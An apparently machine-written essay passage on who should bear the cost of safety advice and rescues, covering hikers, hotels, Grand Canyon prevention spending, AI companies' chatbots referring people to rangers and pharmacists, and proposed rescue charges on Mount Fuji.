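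An entry fee works because everyone pays it, including people who think their plan is sound. Charging for advice would fail because a hiker who most needs to hear about snow sees no reason to pay for it. Advice should therefore be free when hikers receive it.

Grand Canyon National Park could justify paying for prevention because its own budget also paid for rescues. A hotel has no such incentive, because it pays for the time a clerk spends talking to guests while the savings go to the rescue service and the hiker. A tourist board or rescue service that wants those conversations may have to contribute, for instance by sending hotels a daily report on the trails.

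AI companies should pay for correcting their own chatbots, because nobody else can correct them. Whether they should also pay for the calls their chatbots send to rangers and pharmacists depends on whether the chatbots save those workers more time than the referrals take. A chatbot that answers a thousand questions about parking saves a ranger station more time than the station spends on fifty people referred with serious questions. If stations logged which callers came from a chatbot and how many routine calls had disappeared, they and the companies would have a basis for deciding what the companies owe.

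Some Japanese officials want climbers to pay for their own rescue. News On Japan's *Mount Fuji May Tighten Rules After Off-Season Rescue Surge* reports that Shizuoka set up a working group in 2026 to consider enforceable limits on off-season climbing, after local leaders called for tighter controls and rescue charges. A charge may deter people who know they are taking a risk, but it will hardly affect a climber who wrongly believes the route is safe, because she doesn't expect to need rescuing. Once she is in trouble, the charge gives her a reason to delay calling for help.
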